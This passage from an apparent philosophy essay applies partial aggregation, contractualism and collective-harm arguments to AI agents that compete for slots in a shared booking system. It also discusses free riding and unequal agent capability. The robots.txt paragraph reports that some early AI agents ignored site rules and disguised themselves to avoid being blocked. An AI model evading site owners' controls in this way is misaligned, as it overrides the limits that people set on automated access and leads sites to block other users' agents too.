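ban when l ≥ g/10 and Nl > Mg

If 1,001 people each lost six minutes, that would be enough for a ban, but if each loss were one second shorter, even eight billion people losing that much would not be enough. Any precise threshold creates a sharp cutoff like this, and a defender of partial aggregation could instead let claims count gradually more as the loss grows.

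More awkwardly, the threshold a loss must meet to count rises with the winners' gains. Suppose better software saves one of the 100 winners 61 minutes instead of 60. Six minutes is now less than a tenth of the strongest competing claim, so the losers' six million minutes stop counting. The permission then stands because one person gains an extra minute.

Combining the 500 services still doesn't help the losers if the same principals win every time, because the ratio stays at 1 to 60. A test of absolute size could change the verdict. If the rule ignored only losses of less than an hour, a lost minute wouldn't count against a permission for one service, but each loser's combined loss of more than eight hours would count against a permission for all 500. The losers' 500 million minutes would then far outweigh the winners' three million. But an absolute test would also let a lost evening count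 against a death, and enough lost evenings would outweigh the death.

Combining decisions does help under a ratio test when only one side's burdens recur. Tomlin (2017) notes in *On Limited Aggregation* that a lifetime of untreated minor ailments may be relevant to a death even if no single ailment is, and suggests applying the test to a policy or a sequence of decisions. A patient can have many sore throats but dies only once. In the booking system, the winners also return, so burdens recur on both sides.

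The ratio also depends on whether it uses a person's loss from one agent's act or her total loss. If each user loses a total of six minutes to 100 agents, each agent takes 3.6 seconds from her, a thousandth of the hour it saves its principal. If each act is judged separately, her claim is never relevant, even though every agent uses up a thousand hours of other people's time to save one hour. So partial aggregationists can reject this permission only if they first add up each user's losses within her own life. Contractualists can do that when they judge the permission, because it covers all 100 agents.

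### A minute against an hour

A fixed ratio only roughly approximates Voorhoeve's test, and may do so poorly when the stakes are low. Suppose someone in a queue asks to go ahead of you. You would lose a minute and she would save an hour. Refusing would be unkind, but many people would say you were entitled to refuse. If you are, then by Voorhoeve's test a minute is relevant to an hour, and the minutes lost by the million losers can be added together.

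The duty Kamm describes is to put up with a sore throat in order to save a life. But people do not generally think that they must give up a dollar whenever a stranger would gain sixty. We seem to be allowed to favour ourselves by a much larger ratio when nobody has much at stake. This would explain why the viewers' enjoyment seems irrelevant to Jones's agony, while a lost minute doesn't seem irrelevant to a saved hour.

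Voorhoeve writes about health care, so this extends his view. The extension does fit the case in which the 100 winners are patients in severe pain. Refusing one of them a minute that would spare her an hour of pain would be wrong, so the losers' minutes would not count. The permission would then stand for a reason that most of the losers could accept.

### The chain from deaths to headaches

Alastair Norcross, a utilitarian critic, argues that anyone who aggregates some harms must aggregate all of them. Enough cases of a slightly less serious harm would outweigh one death, enough cases of a still less serious harm would outweigh those, and so on down to headaches. If each step is right, some number of headaches must outweigh a death.

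The same chain runs through the booking system, at a threshold of one tenth. Suppose the office can protect only one of three groups:

- One user, who would otherwise lose 60 minutes
- Twenty users, who would each lose 6 minutes
- Four hundred users, who would each lose 36 seconds

The office's choices form a cycle. It should choose the twenty over the one, because 120 minutes outweigh 60, and the four hundred over the twenty, because 240 minutes outweigh 120. But it should choose the one over the four hundred, because 36 seconds is not relevant to an hour.

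Tomlin thinks such a circle is a serious problem for anyone ranking outcomes from better to worse, but much less serious for someone who says only which option to choose. Even a utilitarian can choose in a circle. If C would be very unhappy to lose to A in particular, a utilitarian might pick A over B and B over C, but C over A. Zhang avoids the conclusion in another way, by accepting that enough headaches might do more total harm than a death but denying that the total settles what people owe each other.

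If the office can protect any one of the three groups, Voorhoeve's rule favours the twenty. If the office then learns that it can't protect the one user, it should switch to the four hundred. Norcross, Parfit and John Halstead have objected to this kind of switch. The switch seems to imply that the office should make an effort to find out whether it could help the one user, even though it won't help her either way.

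Voorhoeve replies with a story about a spare room. You would rather live alone, and you have no duty to take in an asylum seeker. Then an old friend asks to stay, and you once promised to put him up. You may not break the promise just to keep the room empty, but you may break it to house the asylum seeker. So you have reason to check whether your friend has written, even if you already know you will turn him down.

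The story shows that an option you won't choose can reasonably affect what else you may do. This point is harder to apply to the booking office. A promise limits what you may do with the room, but the user who loses her hour gains nothing when the office protects people who would lose six minutes instead of those who would lose 36 seconds. Voorhoeve would say that helping the four hundred instead of her disrespects her. That is plausible if her life is at stake, but not if she only has to wait for a tennis court.

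*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, a recent draft paper, challenges partial aggregation with a case that involves no competing claims. An unfathomable number of people wait a few extra minutes for a show because the stage manager was chatting. If the delay matters enormously, our intuitions about small losses are badly wrong, and we shouldn't rely on them to justify helping an injured stagehand rather than starting on time. If it matters little, small losses don't add up even when nothing competes with them. The draft favours the second view and compares moral importance to sprinting ability, since two slow runners don't add up to one Usain Bolt.

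Defenders of partial aggregation can use Zhang's distinction to reply. The delay could be very bad in total even though no viewer has a claim against the stagehand. Our reason for helping him would then be that his injury matters so much more than any one viewer's delay, and we could know that without an intuitive grasp of enormous totals.

### Adding people to both sides

Tomlin's own objection begins with a case in which the office can protect only one of two groups. In group A, one user would lose 60 minutes. In group B, eleven users would lose six minutes each, or 66 in total. Six minutes is a tenth of 60, so the claims of the users in group B count, and the office should protect that group.

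Now ten more users join A and a million join B, each with one minute to lose. Voorhoeve's rule counts a claim only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The strongest claim in B is six minutes, so the new claims in A count and raise its total to 70. The strongest claim in A is 60 minutes, so the new claims in B don't count and its total stays at 66. The office should therefore switch to A, although B gained far more users with the same amount to lose.

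Tomlin shows that partial aggregation still goes wrong under an obvious repair, which is to compare every claim with the largest claim in either group so that equal claims always get the same treatment. Suppose again that 100 users in A would lose a minute each, against the eleven in B. The office should protect A, by 100 minutes to 66. Then someone who would lose an hour joins A. The one-minute losses no longer count next to her hour, so A's total drops to 60 and the office should protect B instead. Tomlin compares this to a lifeboat crew who learn that someone in the group they are about to rescue is dying, and whose ethics adviser then tells them to turn the boat around.

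Tomlin tries two further rules, but each fails in some other case. He suspects that any such rule will either treat equal claims unequally or let a new claim count against the group it joins. He had been prepared to accept partial aggregation until he worked through these cases.

Joe Horton argued in *Always Aggregate* (2018) that no version of the view could avoid the problem. Adapted to the booking system, his case starts with one user in A who would lose an hour and a million users in B who would lose a minute each. The office should protect A. Then eleven users who would each lose six minutes join each group. Since the additions are identical, it seems that the office should still protect A. But the eleven added to B outweigh A's original user, by 66 minutes to 60, and B's million easily outweigh the eleven added to A. Each part of A is outweighed by a part of B whose claims are relevant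 to it, which is a good reason to protect B.

### Global and local relevance

Voorhoeve's rule is *global*, because it determines once, for the whole decision, whether a claim counts. Victor Tadros proposes a *local* rule, on which a lost minute can't help cancel a lost hour but can cancel another lost minute, or part of a six-minute loss.

Zhang turns this into a procedure. It first sets aside any claim that could not affect the strongest claims, even indirectly through others. The remaining claims then cancel each other, starting with the weakest, to determine whether the strongest survive. In Tomlin's first case, ten of the million minutes in B cancel the ten in A, and the rest cannot count against an hour. That leaves 60 minutes in A against 66 in B, so the office still protects B. The lifeboat also stays on course under this procedure, because the 100 lost minutes in A cancel the six-minute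 losses in B, leaving no claims against the person with an hour at stake.

In Horton's case, the million minutes cancel the six-minute losses in A, and the six-minute losses in B then outweigh the hour. Zhang accepts that the office should switch to B. He denies that this is absurd, because the newcomers add equal weight to both sides but also introduce six-minute losses in A, which the million users' minutes can count against.

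The order in which losses cancel can change which group wins. Suppose one user in A would lose an hour and eleven users in B would lose six minutes each. Another million users in each group would lose one minute each. B wins if the one-minute losses cancel each other first, but A wins if its one-minute losses first cancel B's six-minute losses. Zhang chooses the first order because, under the second, B's million users could fairly resent being left out while A's million are counted.

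Aart van Gils and Tomlin consider a procedure that starts with the strongest claims and works down, but they reject it because of Kamm's sore throat case, in which a rescuer can either save A or save B and also cure C's sore throat. Under this procedure, A's and B's claims cancel out, so C's sore throat determines who lives. Zhang's procedure sets the sore throat aside at the beginning because it isn't relevant to A's life. He accepts that the rescuer may save A no matter how many sore throats she could cure by saving B.

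That answer looks worse when people compete for a booking. Suppose two users, A and B, want the same appointment, and whoever misses it will wait an hour longer. A will get it if the office allows extra moves, and B will get it if the office bans them. The contest between their agents also delays a million other users by a minute each. The two hours cancel out, and at a threshold of one tenth Zhang's procedure ignores the minutes, so the office may allow the contest. Yet allowing it only moves the hour's wait from A to B and wastes almost two years of other users' time in total. The procedure that van Gils and Tomlin reject would ban the contest, which seems right.

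Zhang's better answer is that the threshold is wrong for this case. On his account of relevance, claims to a few minutes should count, because a claim to an hour's convenience doesn't disable them. The dispute about what makes a claim relevant therefore matters more here than the dispute about procedures.

The booking office may also not have to choose between whole groups. Tomlin points out that hospitals usually have a budget and can help some patients of every kind. Suppose the office can cheaply give one user back her hour and has money left over. It could then spare a few users six minutes each or a great many users one minute each. Under a global rule, the office would still ignore the one-minute claims because one user had an hour at stake, even though she has already got it back. It would make more sense to compare only the remaining claims.

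### When the losses fall unevenly

The examples so far have given every loser the same loss, but real queues don't work that way. The million lost minutes could fall on different numbers of people:

| Who loses the million minutes | Strict pairwise comparison | Partial aggregation, threshold of one tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 people lose 1 minute each | Permission stands | Permission stands |
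| 100,000 people lose 10 minutes each | Permission stands | Ban |
| 10,000 people lose 100 minutes each | Ban | Ban |

Partial aggregation changes the verdict only in the middle row. An office that reported only the average delay could not tell which row described its case.

Small delays can also have grave results for a few people. Voorhoeve defends public treatment of minor ailments on similar grounds, since an untreated cold occasionally turns into a life-threatening lung infection, and in a large population this will happen to somebody. Likewise, if delaying a clinic appointment by a day lets a treatable cancer spread in one patient out of 100,000, ten of the million users face a harm that makes the winners' convenience irrelevant.

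One might object that each patient has only a weak complaint, because each bears only a one in 100,000 risk. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, argues that the strength of such a complaint depends on where the uncertainty comes from. In one of his cases, a government must choose between a hazard that will certainly cost one man his leg and a dust cloud that will kill the one person among forty million Californians who has a particular genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who she is, but she already exists and the dust would certainly kill her, so Steuwer counts her complaint in full. If a random device picked the victim instead, he would discount each person's complaint for the low risk.

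Patients with undetected cancer are like the person with the predisposition. They already have the disease when the agents start competing for appointments, and their objection to the delay counts in full, even though nobody can yet identify them. Pairwise comparison then rules out the permission without adding up harms across people.

Partial aggregation still permits losses that stay tiny for everyone, even over a whole year. Suppose the 100 winners' agents take only ten seconds from each of the million users. The users lose 116 days in total, while the winners save about four. But refusing to hold a door for ten seconds when it would save a stranger an hour seems wrong, not just unkind. If it is wrong, nobody may put her own ten seconds ahead of a stranger's hour, so Voorhoeve's test still permits the agents to impose these losses.

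## When no single agent makes a difference

A principal may agree that the combined harm is wrong and still excuse her own agent. She can say that the booking system is slow because a million agents keep checking it, but that it would be just as slow without hers. Every other principal can say the same. If they are all correct, a million people are waiting longer than they need to and nobody has done anything wrong.

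An agent could not quite use this excuse for the extra move in the earlier example, because the move delayed every other user by 0.9 milliseconds. But many requests to a real system delay nobody. The excuse has mostly troubled consequentialists, who judge an act only by its results and so cannot condemn an act that has none. It is awkward for contractualists too, because a person can hardly complain about an act that made no difference to her.

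### The harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each do almost nothing. In the version Nefsky gives in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, each torturer turns a dial up one notch, slightly increasing the electric current through one victim. The victim feels nothing at the lowest setting and excruciating pain at the highest, but he can't tell any setting from the next. If each torturer gets fifty dollars for her turn, each can say that she took the money and the victim felt no worse.

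Parfit answered that an act that harms nobody on its own may still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that together cause harm. He thought we need such a principle even where the effects are large. If two assassins shoot someone through the heart at the same instant, and either bullet would have killed him, neither assassin makes a difference, but acquitting both would be absurd.

The principle implies that the torturers act wrongly and, apparently, that the million agents do too. But it is hard to decide which acts belong to the set. A torturer can reply that hers doesn't, because the victim would suffer just as much without it. Parfit tried to define the set more exactly, and later withdrew one of his attempts after criticism. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, reports that critics found another problem. Parfit's solution assumes that some set of acts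 does the least harm, but also that adding or removing one act never changes the harm.

Nefsky doubts that any appeal to the group can work until someone explains what the single act contributes. She imagines several people pushing a car uphill, including Small, an adult with the muscles of a two-year-old. The car goes no faster when he pushes, and the others have to push just as hard. If he stands aside, they can't fairly complain that he left his share of the work to them, because his pushing was never part of it. A torturer who leaves the dial alone seems to be in Small's position.

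Shared intentions don't help much either. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what they do together if each intends to do her part in a joint project. But drivers aren't jointly trying to warm the climate, and agents looking for appointments aren't jointly trying to slow the system down.

A simpler idea is to divide the harm evenly and hold each agent responsible for a millionth of it. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects this kind of division with an example adapted from Parfit. Five rescuers save 25 people, although four rescuers would have been enough. An even division credits each rescuer with five lives, so the fifth could claim to do more good by staying than by leaving to save one person elsewhere, even though she saves nobody by staying.

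### The thousandth request

Kagan himself answers that the principal isn't entitled to be sure that her agent made no difference. In many cases most acts change nothing and a few change a great deal. For example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A customer who doesn't know how many he has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, which would make 25 more chickens suffer. The expected effect of her purchase is therefore one chicken's suffering, and it would be the same if the crates held 100.

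Now suppose that every thousandth request to the booking system makes it pause, and that each pause costs its users 1,000 minutes in total. An agent that knows nothing about its place in the sequence should expect its request to cost

(1/1,000) × 1,000 minutes = 1 minute

If the request is worth only ten seconds to the principal, a consequentialist will condemn it, even though 999 in 1,000 such requests do no harm.

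Kagan then corrects the example slightly, because a purchase's effect depends on the day's total and not on its place in line. If 67 customers buy chickens, the fiftieth causes the second order. But if she had stayed at home, the next customer would have caused it instead, so no single purchase made a difference that day. If exactly 50 customers had come, every purchase would have made a difference. Likewise, if agents send 67,400 requests in a day, no single request makes a difference, but if they send 67,000, every request does. The chance that the total is an exact multiple of 1,000 is still one in 1,000, so the expected loss is still a minute.

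People who act often cannot count on this kind of luck. An agent that checks for openings once a minute sends 525,600 requests a year. In this system, it would cause about 525 extra pauses and take a total of one year of other people's time, so its principal could not plausibly claim to have been lucky every time. A paper by Säde Hormio, summarised by Campbell and Torpman (2024) in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, also shifts attention from isolated acts to patterns of behaviour, though her main concern is whether people act consistently with their values.

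But a contractualist can't give much weight to Kagan's minute, because it is a sum over different people. If a pause delays all the users equally, each loses 60 milliseconds, and a single request costs each of them an expected 60 microseconds. The blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) sets out Nefsky's related doubt about expected value. Either the chance of making a difference is tiny, or the difference is. A pause combines a small chance with a tiny loss for each person. If one unlucky user lost all 1,000 minutes instead, she would have a serious complaint afterwards, and the dispute between the ex ante and ex post views would arise again.

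### Slack in the system

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) thinks that Kagan assumes too much ignorance. In his example, Richard makes paper T-shirts in his basement. He prints 20,000 a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gets rid of the rest cheaply. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the following month.

By Kagan's reasoning, each buyer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing Richard to print 5,000 more shirts, so she should expect to cause one more to be printed. But anyone who knows Richard's sales record can tell that he won't sell exactly 18,001. If his monthly sales followed a bell curve with an average of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, the expected effect of buying a shirt would be less than a millionth of a shirt.

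Slack does not have to be plentiful to have this effect, as long as it is reliable. Budolfson compares it to a dependable lead in an election, which makes a deciding vote extraordinarily unlikely. He also gives the example of turning off your lights, which affects a large power grid too little for the power stations to respond. On his account, the chance of causing harm depends mostly on how far demand usually is from the nearest tipping point, which people often know something about.

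The same could be true of a booking system. If it can handle 100,000 checks a minute and the agents reliably make 60,000 to 70,000, one more check harms nobody.

But then the agents as a group do no harm either. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), another blog post, makes this point by asking how many people would have to change their behaviour together to use up the slack. If the reasons for ignoring one person's effect are equally good reasons for ignoring the group's, individual and collective morality do not conflict. When a system has room for everyone, for example, nobody needs an excuse for using it.

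The excuse matters when the system is far beyond its limit. Suppose the system runs smoothly below 400,000 checks an hour and very slowly above that, and a million agents each make one check an hour. If one agent stops, 999,999 checks remain and nobody waits any less. About 600,000 agents would have to stop before anybody benefited. Budolfson's objection is most troubling here, because each principal can truthfully say that her agent's restraint would achieve nothing, even though the agents together are wasting everyone's time.

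### Harm without a threshold

Kagan's reply also needs the torturers' dial to have a tipping point. He argues that it must have one, although it doesn't seem to. If the victim is asked at every setting whether he is in pain, he will say "no" at the bottom and "yes" at the top. His answer must therefore change at some setting, and the torturer who turned the dial to it made a difference to how he feels. Kagan accepts that the change might be very slight, such as the victim reporting mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten.

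Spiekermann, drawing on an earlier reply by Nefsky, thinks this treats two questions as one. At some setting the victim might say both that it feels just like the last one and that it now hurts. Similarly, a long row of colour patches can fade from green to orange even though nobody can tell any patch from the one beside it. If feelings work like this, a series of changes, each too small to feel, can add up to agony.

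The matter is still in dispute. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) agrees that Nefsky found serious faults in Kagan's argument but points out that she did not show his conclusion to be false. He argues that the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every case of this kind.

Whether a single AI agent makes a difference depends largely on the kind of harm. A user either gets the last appointment on Tuesday or doesn't, and the computer records which request took it. In another case, loyal agents post friendly, slightly generic recommendations for their principals' businesses on a neighbourhood forum. Residents enjoy the forum when it has ten such posts, but have stopped reading it by the time it has ten thousand. Even with perfect information about every reader, it would be odd to look for the one post that ruined it.

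### Helping without making the difference

Nefsky's own solution rejects an assumption both sides share, that an act that makes no difference must be useless. She explains it with another of Parfit's cases. Ten thousand men lie in the desert in terrible thirst, and ten thousand people nearby can each pour a pint of water into a cart. The cart will divide the water equally among the men, so each pint gives each man one extra drop, too little for him to notice.

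Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that an act can make progress towards a better outcome even if it will not determine which outcome occurs. So pouring in a pint may help to relieve the men's thirst even though no single pint changes how they feel. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, finds the same idea in ordinary thinking about elections. A Clinton supporter may see her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory without thinking it will decide the result.

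Nefsky argues that a reason to give up the pint must be connected to the men's thirst. If you should give it up only because other people have given up theirs, you could just as well pour it on the ground. If the point is to express solidarity, you could hold up a banner and keep the water. Likewise, a principal whose only duty was to show goodwill could fulfill it by having her agent attach an apology to every request.

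Nefsky's reasoning implies that a check could help to slow the booking system even if no single check made the difference between fast and slow. That sounds right while the number of agents who will check is still uncertain. It is less convincing once a million checks have overloaded a system that fails at 400,000, since it's hard to see what the last one adds. Fanciullo, in *What is the point of helping?*, argues that Nefsky's account gives troubling results in some cases, and that if we sometimes have a reason to act without making a difference, it can't be the reason she identifies. A contractualist would also need some measure of helping before comparing it with what the principal would lose by holding back.

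Spiekermann offers a different answer, but only as a sketch. He considers sets of acts that are just large enough for the victim to notice. If the victim can feel two notches but not one, each torturer's turn belongs to several pairs that he can feel. A turn adds to the expected harm if there is some chance that the rest of such a set will go ahead and some chance that none of it will.

This depends on the other torturers still having a choice. Suppose one torturer arrives late and finds that the other 999 have already acted. Spiekermann thinks she is permitted to go ahead, because nothing the others do can now combine with her act to make a difference. Parfit was inclined to disagree. A principal who knew for certain that a million other agents would overload the system could use the late torturer's defence.

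### Agents that can see the load

Kagan accepts that his argument fails when people know enough. He imagines a light at the butcher's counter that is green when the next purchase is harmless and yellow when it will cause another order. He also imagines a group that knows how many purchases cause an order and how many other customers will come that day. If the group phones a customer and tells her that 66 other people will buy chickens and that orders go out at multiples of 25, the expected harm of her purchase is zero.

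Shoppers don't get calls like this, but an AI agent could get similar information with every request. If the booking system displays its current load, an agent can see that 412 requests have come in since the last pause, so its own won't cause one. Averaging over possible outcomes to allow for ignorance no longer makes sense, because the request will lose people either 1,000 minutes or none, and the agent can often tell which.

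With the same information, an agent would also know when the count had reached 999. If the count resets every minute, the agent could then save other people 1,000 minutes by waiting a few seconds. A fully loyal agent wouldn't wait, but its principal could no longer say that the agent probably did no harm.

Even with a live display of the count, an agent can't be sure that its request is harmless unless it also knows how many more will follow. As Kagan's correction shows, the 412th request may matter if exactly 588 more arrive before the count resets.

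Other agents are reading the same display. If it shows room for 1,000 more requests and 50,000 agents look at it in the same second, each may correctly conclude that there is room for one more. They may then all act on it, much as the fifty agents in the road experiment reacted alike to one traffic warning, and their combined requests can cause harm that a single request would not.

### One rule for a million copies

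Copies of one model with the same instructions will tend to respond to the same reading in the same way, and somebody chose the rule they follow. Suppose a developer turns on an extra daily check for a million agents. Nobody needs to work out the odds of a pause, because if every thousandth request causes one, the developer adds exactly 1,000 pauses a day, and users lose a million minutes to them.

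The objections to Kagan have little force against a decision of this size. A system with room for 50,000 more requests can absorb one agent's check, but not a million. If the extra checks have already overloaded the system, the developer can bring it back below its limit by turning them off. It also doesn't matter whether there is a sharp threshold, because the developer controls the whole dial, not just one notch, and everyone agrees that the victim can tell the bottom setting from the top.

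Spiekermann's approach shows how much the copying matters. Suppose people would notice 100 agents' acts together but not any one of them alone. If the other 99 agents each tossed a coin to decide whether to act, the chance that all of them would act would be less than one in a billion billion billion, but if they all followed a single toss, it would be one in two.

It doesn't follow that one principal's choice has become more important. If she changes the setting on her own agent, the other copies carry on as before. Their similarity to her agent gives her no control over them. On Spiekermann's view, she may even have a better excuse if the developer has already fixed what they will do. The developer can't use that excuse before releasing the agents, because it is still deciding how they will behave.

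The developer's size also matters. A developer with 10,000 agents would add exactly ten pauses a day. One with 500 would have an even chance of adding a pause, and might do no harm in a system with reliable slack. So a small developer can sometimes make the same excuse as a single principal.

A large developer might try to hand the decision back to its users by asking each of them to tick a box. There would then be a million separate choices, none of which would make a difference on its own. Budolfson describes a similar loophole for factory farmers, who could add so much waste to the supply chain that no single purchase made a difference. Buying their chickens would then look innocent while more animals suffered. But if the developer can predict that 80 percent of its users will tick the box, its decision to offer the box to all of them adds 800,000 requests a day, even though each user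 decides about only one agent.

So the developer can't say that its choice makes no difference. But nobody's loss is larger than when the agents acted separately. A million minutes a day is still one minute for each user, and she still can't count other users' minutes in her objection. Her own add up to about six hours over the year. If the extra check makes everyone worse off, as the extra move did, those six hours are enough for her to reject it.

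But if the check also saves 100 favoured principals an hour a day, each of them gains far more than a victim loses. Strict pairwise comparison then permits the check, just as it permitted the strong agents. The developer's owner may have an even larger complaint against a ban if her business depends on the feature. Identifying who caused the loss lets a victim direct her complaint to them, but it doesn't strengthen the complaint.

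### If rivals would fill the gap

A developer might make the same excuse as the principal, that removing the extra check would only drive its users to a rival whose agents check just as often. The system would be as slow as before, and the developer would have lost its customers for nothing.

The strength of the excuse depends on how many users would leave. Suppose the developer has 400,000 of the million users, and a quarter of them switch to a rival when its agents stop making the extra check. The other 300,000 agents no longer make it, which saves people 300,000 minutes a day. For the excuse to work completely, nearly every user would have to notice the change and mind enough to switch. That is unlikely if the check saves each user ten seconds a day. It is much more likely if the check is a user's only chance of getting a clinic appointment this month, so the excuse is probably strongest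 where agents compete most fiercely.

If everyone would in fact switch, the developer is rather like one of Parfit's two assassins, since the harm will happen whatever it does. Spiekermann mentions a reply to Parfit by Frank Jackson, who thinks consequentialists should accept that neither assassin acted wrongly if the other was certain to shoot anyway, whereas Parfit's principle would imply that both did.

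But rival developers depend on one another more than Jackson's assassins do. Suppose there are five, and each keeps the extra check because of the other four. All five are still deciding, and each may decide differently if the others do, whereas the 999 earlier turns of the dial were already fixed.

Under contractualism, the permission to add the check cannot itself be justified by pointing out that rivals will add it too. A principle that permits one developer to add the check also permits the others, so that defence would be circular. Murphy would still object that a single developer has to act in the world as it is, where the rivals' agents are already checking. If all its users would leave, a developer that held back alone would lose its business and save nobody any time, and it is hard to see whom it would wrong by including the check.

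Scanlon later suggested something less demanding, that people should say publicly that a norm is needed and that they would comply with it. Such a statement would be little more than a gesture if it came from one principal in a million. But if one of five developers promised to remove the check provided the other four did the same, the others could accept the offer.

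## Unfair advantage as a personal complaint

A user who loses a minute to somebody's stronger agent may mind both the delay and the fact that the same 100 people always come first in a system meant for everyone. The second complaint is about how the permission treats her, so the individualist restriction allows it, and its strength need not depend on how long she waited.

### Objecting to special treatment

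Scanlon has never limited complaints to losses of well-being. In the 1998 book, one reason for rejecting a principle is that it arbitrarily favours some people's claims over identical claims made by others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a lawn that survives as long as 90 percent of people keep off it, and a rule that lets only members of a privileged racial minority walk on it. Someone outside the minority could object to this rule even if she would prefer one that kept everyone off, herself included. According to the entry, she objects because the rule treats race as a reason for letting people onto the grass, not out of envy.

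The booking system allows a similar comparison. Over a year of 500 services, a user who never wins loses 500 minutes, whether the winners are random or the same 100 principals every time. If the winners are random, she has been unlucky, like about 95 percent of the others. If the same principals always win, she loses just as much but never had a chance, and she can ask why.

### Taking what other people leave

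People can also give themselves special treatment. Suppose users have adopted a norm against the extra move from the earlier example, which saves a principal 10 minutes and takes 15 minutes from everyone else combined. A thousand principals let their agents ignore the norm. Each saves 10 minutes, and each other user loses 0.9 seconds. If only time counts, nobody has much of a complaint against the thousand.

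In 1955, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described what is wrong with this. When people limit their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to the same restraint from those who have benefited from theirs. Rawls developed the idea into what he called the *duty of fair play*. Someone who takes the benefits without doing her share is a *free rider*.

Contractualists can explain this complaint without adding across lives. A free rider makes the extra move because it saves her 10 minutes, but 999,000 other people have the same reason. A principle that excuses only the thousand free riders must have some ground for singling them out, and their unwillingness to comply isn't a good enough one. If the principle excuses everybody, everybody ends up five minutes worse off than under a ban. Taking turns wouldn't help. With a thousand extra moves a day, each user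 would save 10 minutes once every thousand days, but lose 15 minutes to other people's moves in that time. Taking turns would work well on the lawn, where a tenth of the people can walk without doing any harm.

Robert Nozick attacked the duty of fair play in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined that you live in a neighbourhood with 364 other adults. They set up a public address system, and each runs it for a day, playing records and telling stories. You have enjoyed listening for 138 days when your turn comes. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up the day, because you never asked for the entertainment and might rather have none of it than spend a day providing it.

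A principal never asked a million strangers to restrain their agents. Rawls limited the duty of fair play to people who willingly accept the benefits, but it is hard to say what would count as accepting a shorter queue, since nobody who uses the system can refuse it.

Garrett Cullity, in *Moral Free Riding* (1995), thinks that free riders act unfairly because they give themselves a privilege over the people who contribute, whether or not they have accepted the benefit. He agrees that you can't charge people for just any benefit. In one of his examples, enterprising elves repair the shoes you left outside overnight and then send you a bill. You owe them nothing, because almost everyone would be worse off if people could generally demand payment for services nobody had ordered. A norm against extra moves passes this test, since each user loses 10 minutes under it and saves 15. The free rider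 also does more than overhear her neighbours' records, because her agent takes places that other people's restraint has left open.

Something like this has happened on the web. Many sites have a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone. Compliance is voluntary. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, report that most scrapers respected these files, but some early AI agents ignored them and disguised themselves to avoid being blocked. Site owners responded by treating all automated traffic as malicious. The owner of an agent that respects robots.txt can therefore complain about the agents that don't, even if their visits never delayed her, because sites may now block her agent too.

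But the 100 constant winners are not free riders if the other users' agents are competing as hard as they can and losing. Even if the others did hold back, the winners could give Nozick's reply that they would not gain overall from the scheme, since a norm of restraint would take an hour from each winner and save her a minute. The losers therefore need a complaint about the inequality itself.

### Stronger and weaker representatives

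Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish three inequalities between people: some have no usable agent, some have worse agents and some can run fewer at once. Several mediocre agents may together beat one good one, so someone with enough money can make up for having worse agents by running more of them. Sharp and colleagues think agents differ from earlier technologies because people can delegate to many at once and because the agents compete directly with each other.

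Some evidence exists on how much a weaker agent costs its principal. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared three weaker models with it. When a weak model sold to the strong one, the seller received 9.5 percent less on average than when the strong model played both sides, and 14 percent less in the worst case. A buyer with a weak agent paid only 1 to 2 percent more. Expensive property probably drives these percentages, since the average payment was about $1.4 million. All of the models are also now old.

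The weaker agents also made mistakes, and poorer buyers suffered most from them. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted deals above its user's budget nearly 12 percent of the time, but no model did so when the budget was at least the retail price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a more recent study of supply contracts, also found that more capable models avoided bad deals more reliably and realised more of the possible gains from trade. Replacing a weak agent may therefore increase the total gains from trade as well as move money from one side to the other.

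For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a $100 budget and let Claude agents trade their real belongings in an office market. In some versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting the small model Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5, then the company's best. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, while the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did.

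The participants didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the deals made by Opus agents 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. None of them had lost money through a weaker agent, because the company carried out only the trades from a market in which everyone had Opus. But if the same thing happened outside the office, people with weaker agents might not know that they should switch.

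The participants also could not make up for a weak agent by telling it to be tough. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices once Anthropic controlled for higher asking prices. Other evidence suggests that instructions matter. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote their own agents' instructions, and the results varied more than when people negotiated with each other. If instructions matter, people who write them well have an advantage even when everyone uses the same model.

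None of these experiments involved a booking system. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) mention richer users' agents monopolising appointment slots, but only as a hypothetical example.

### Whether a weaker agent is an injustice

If people with weaker agents lose out, it doesn't follow that anyone has treated them unfairly. Someone who lives next door to a clinic can always get there first when a patient cancels, and nobody thinks she has to give up that advantage for the others' sake. People also tolerate large differences in the quality of lawyers and financial advisers. Sharp and colleagues ask whether unequal agents call for a stricter standard, and leave the question open.

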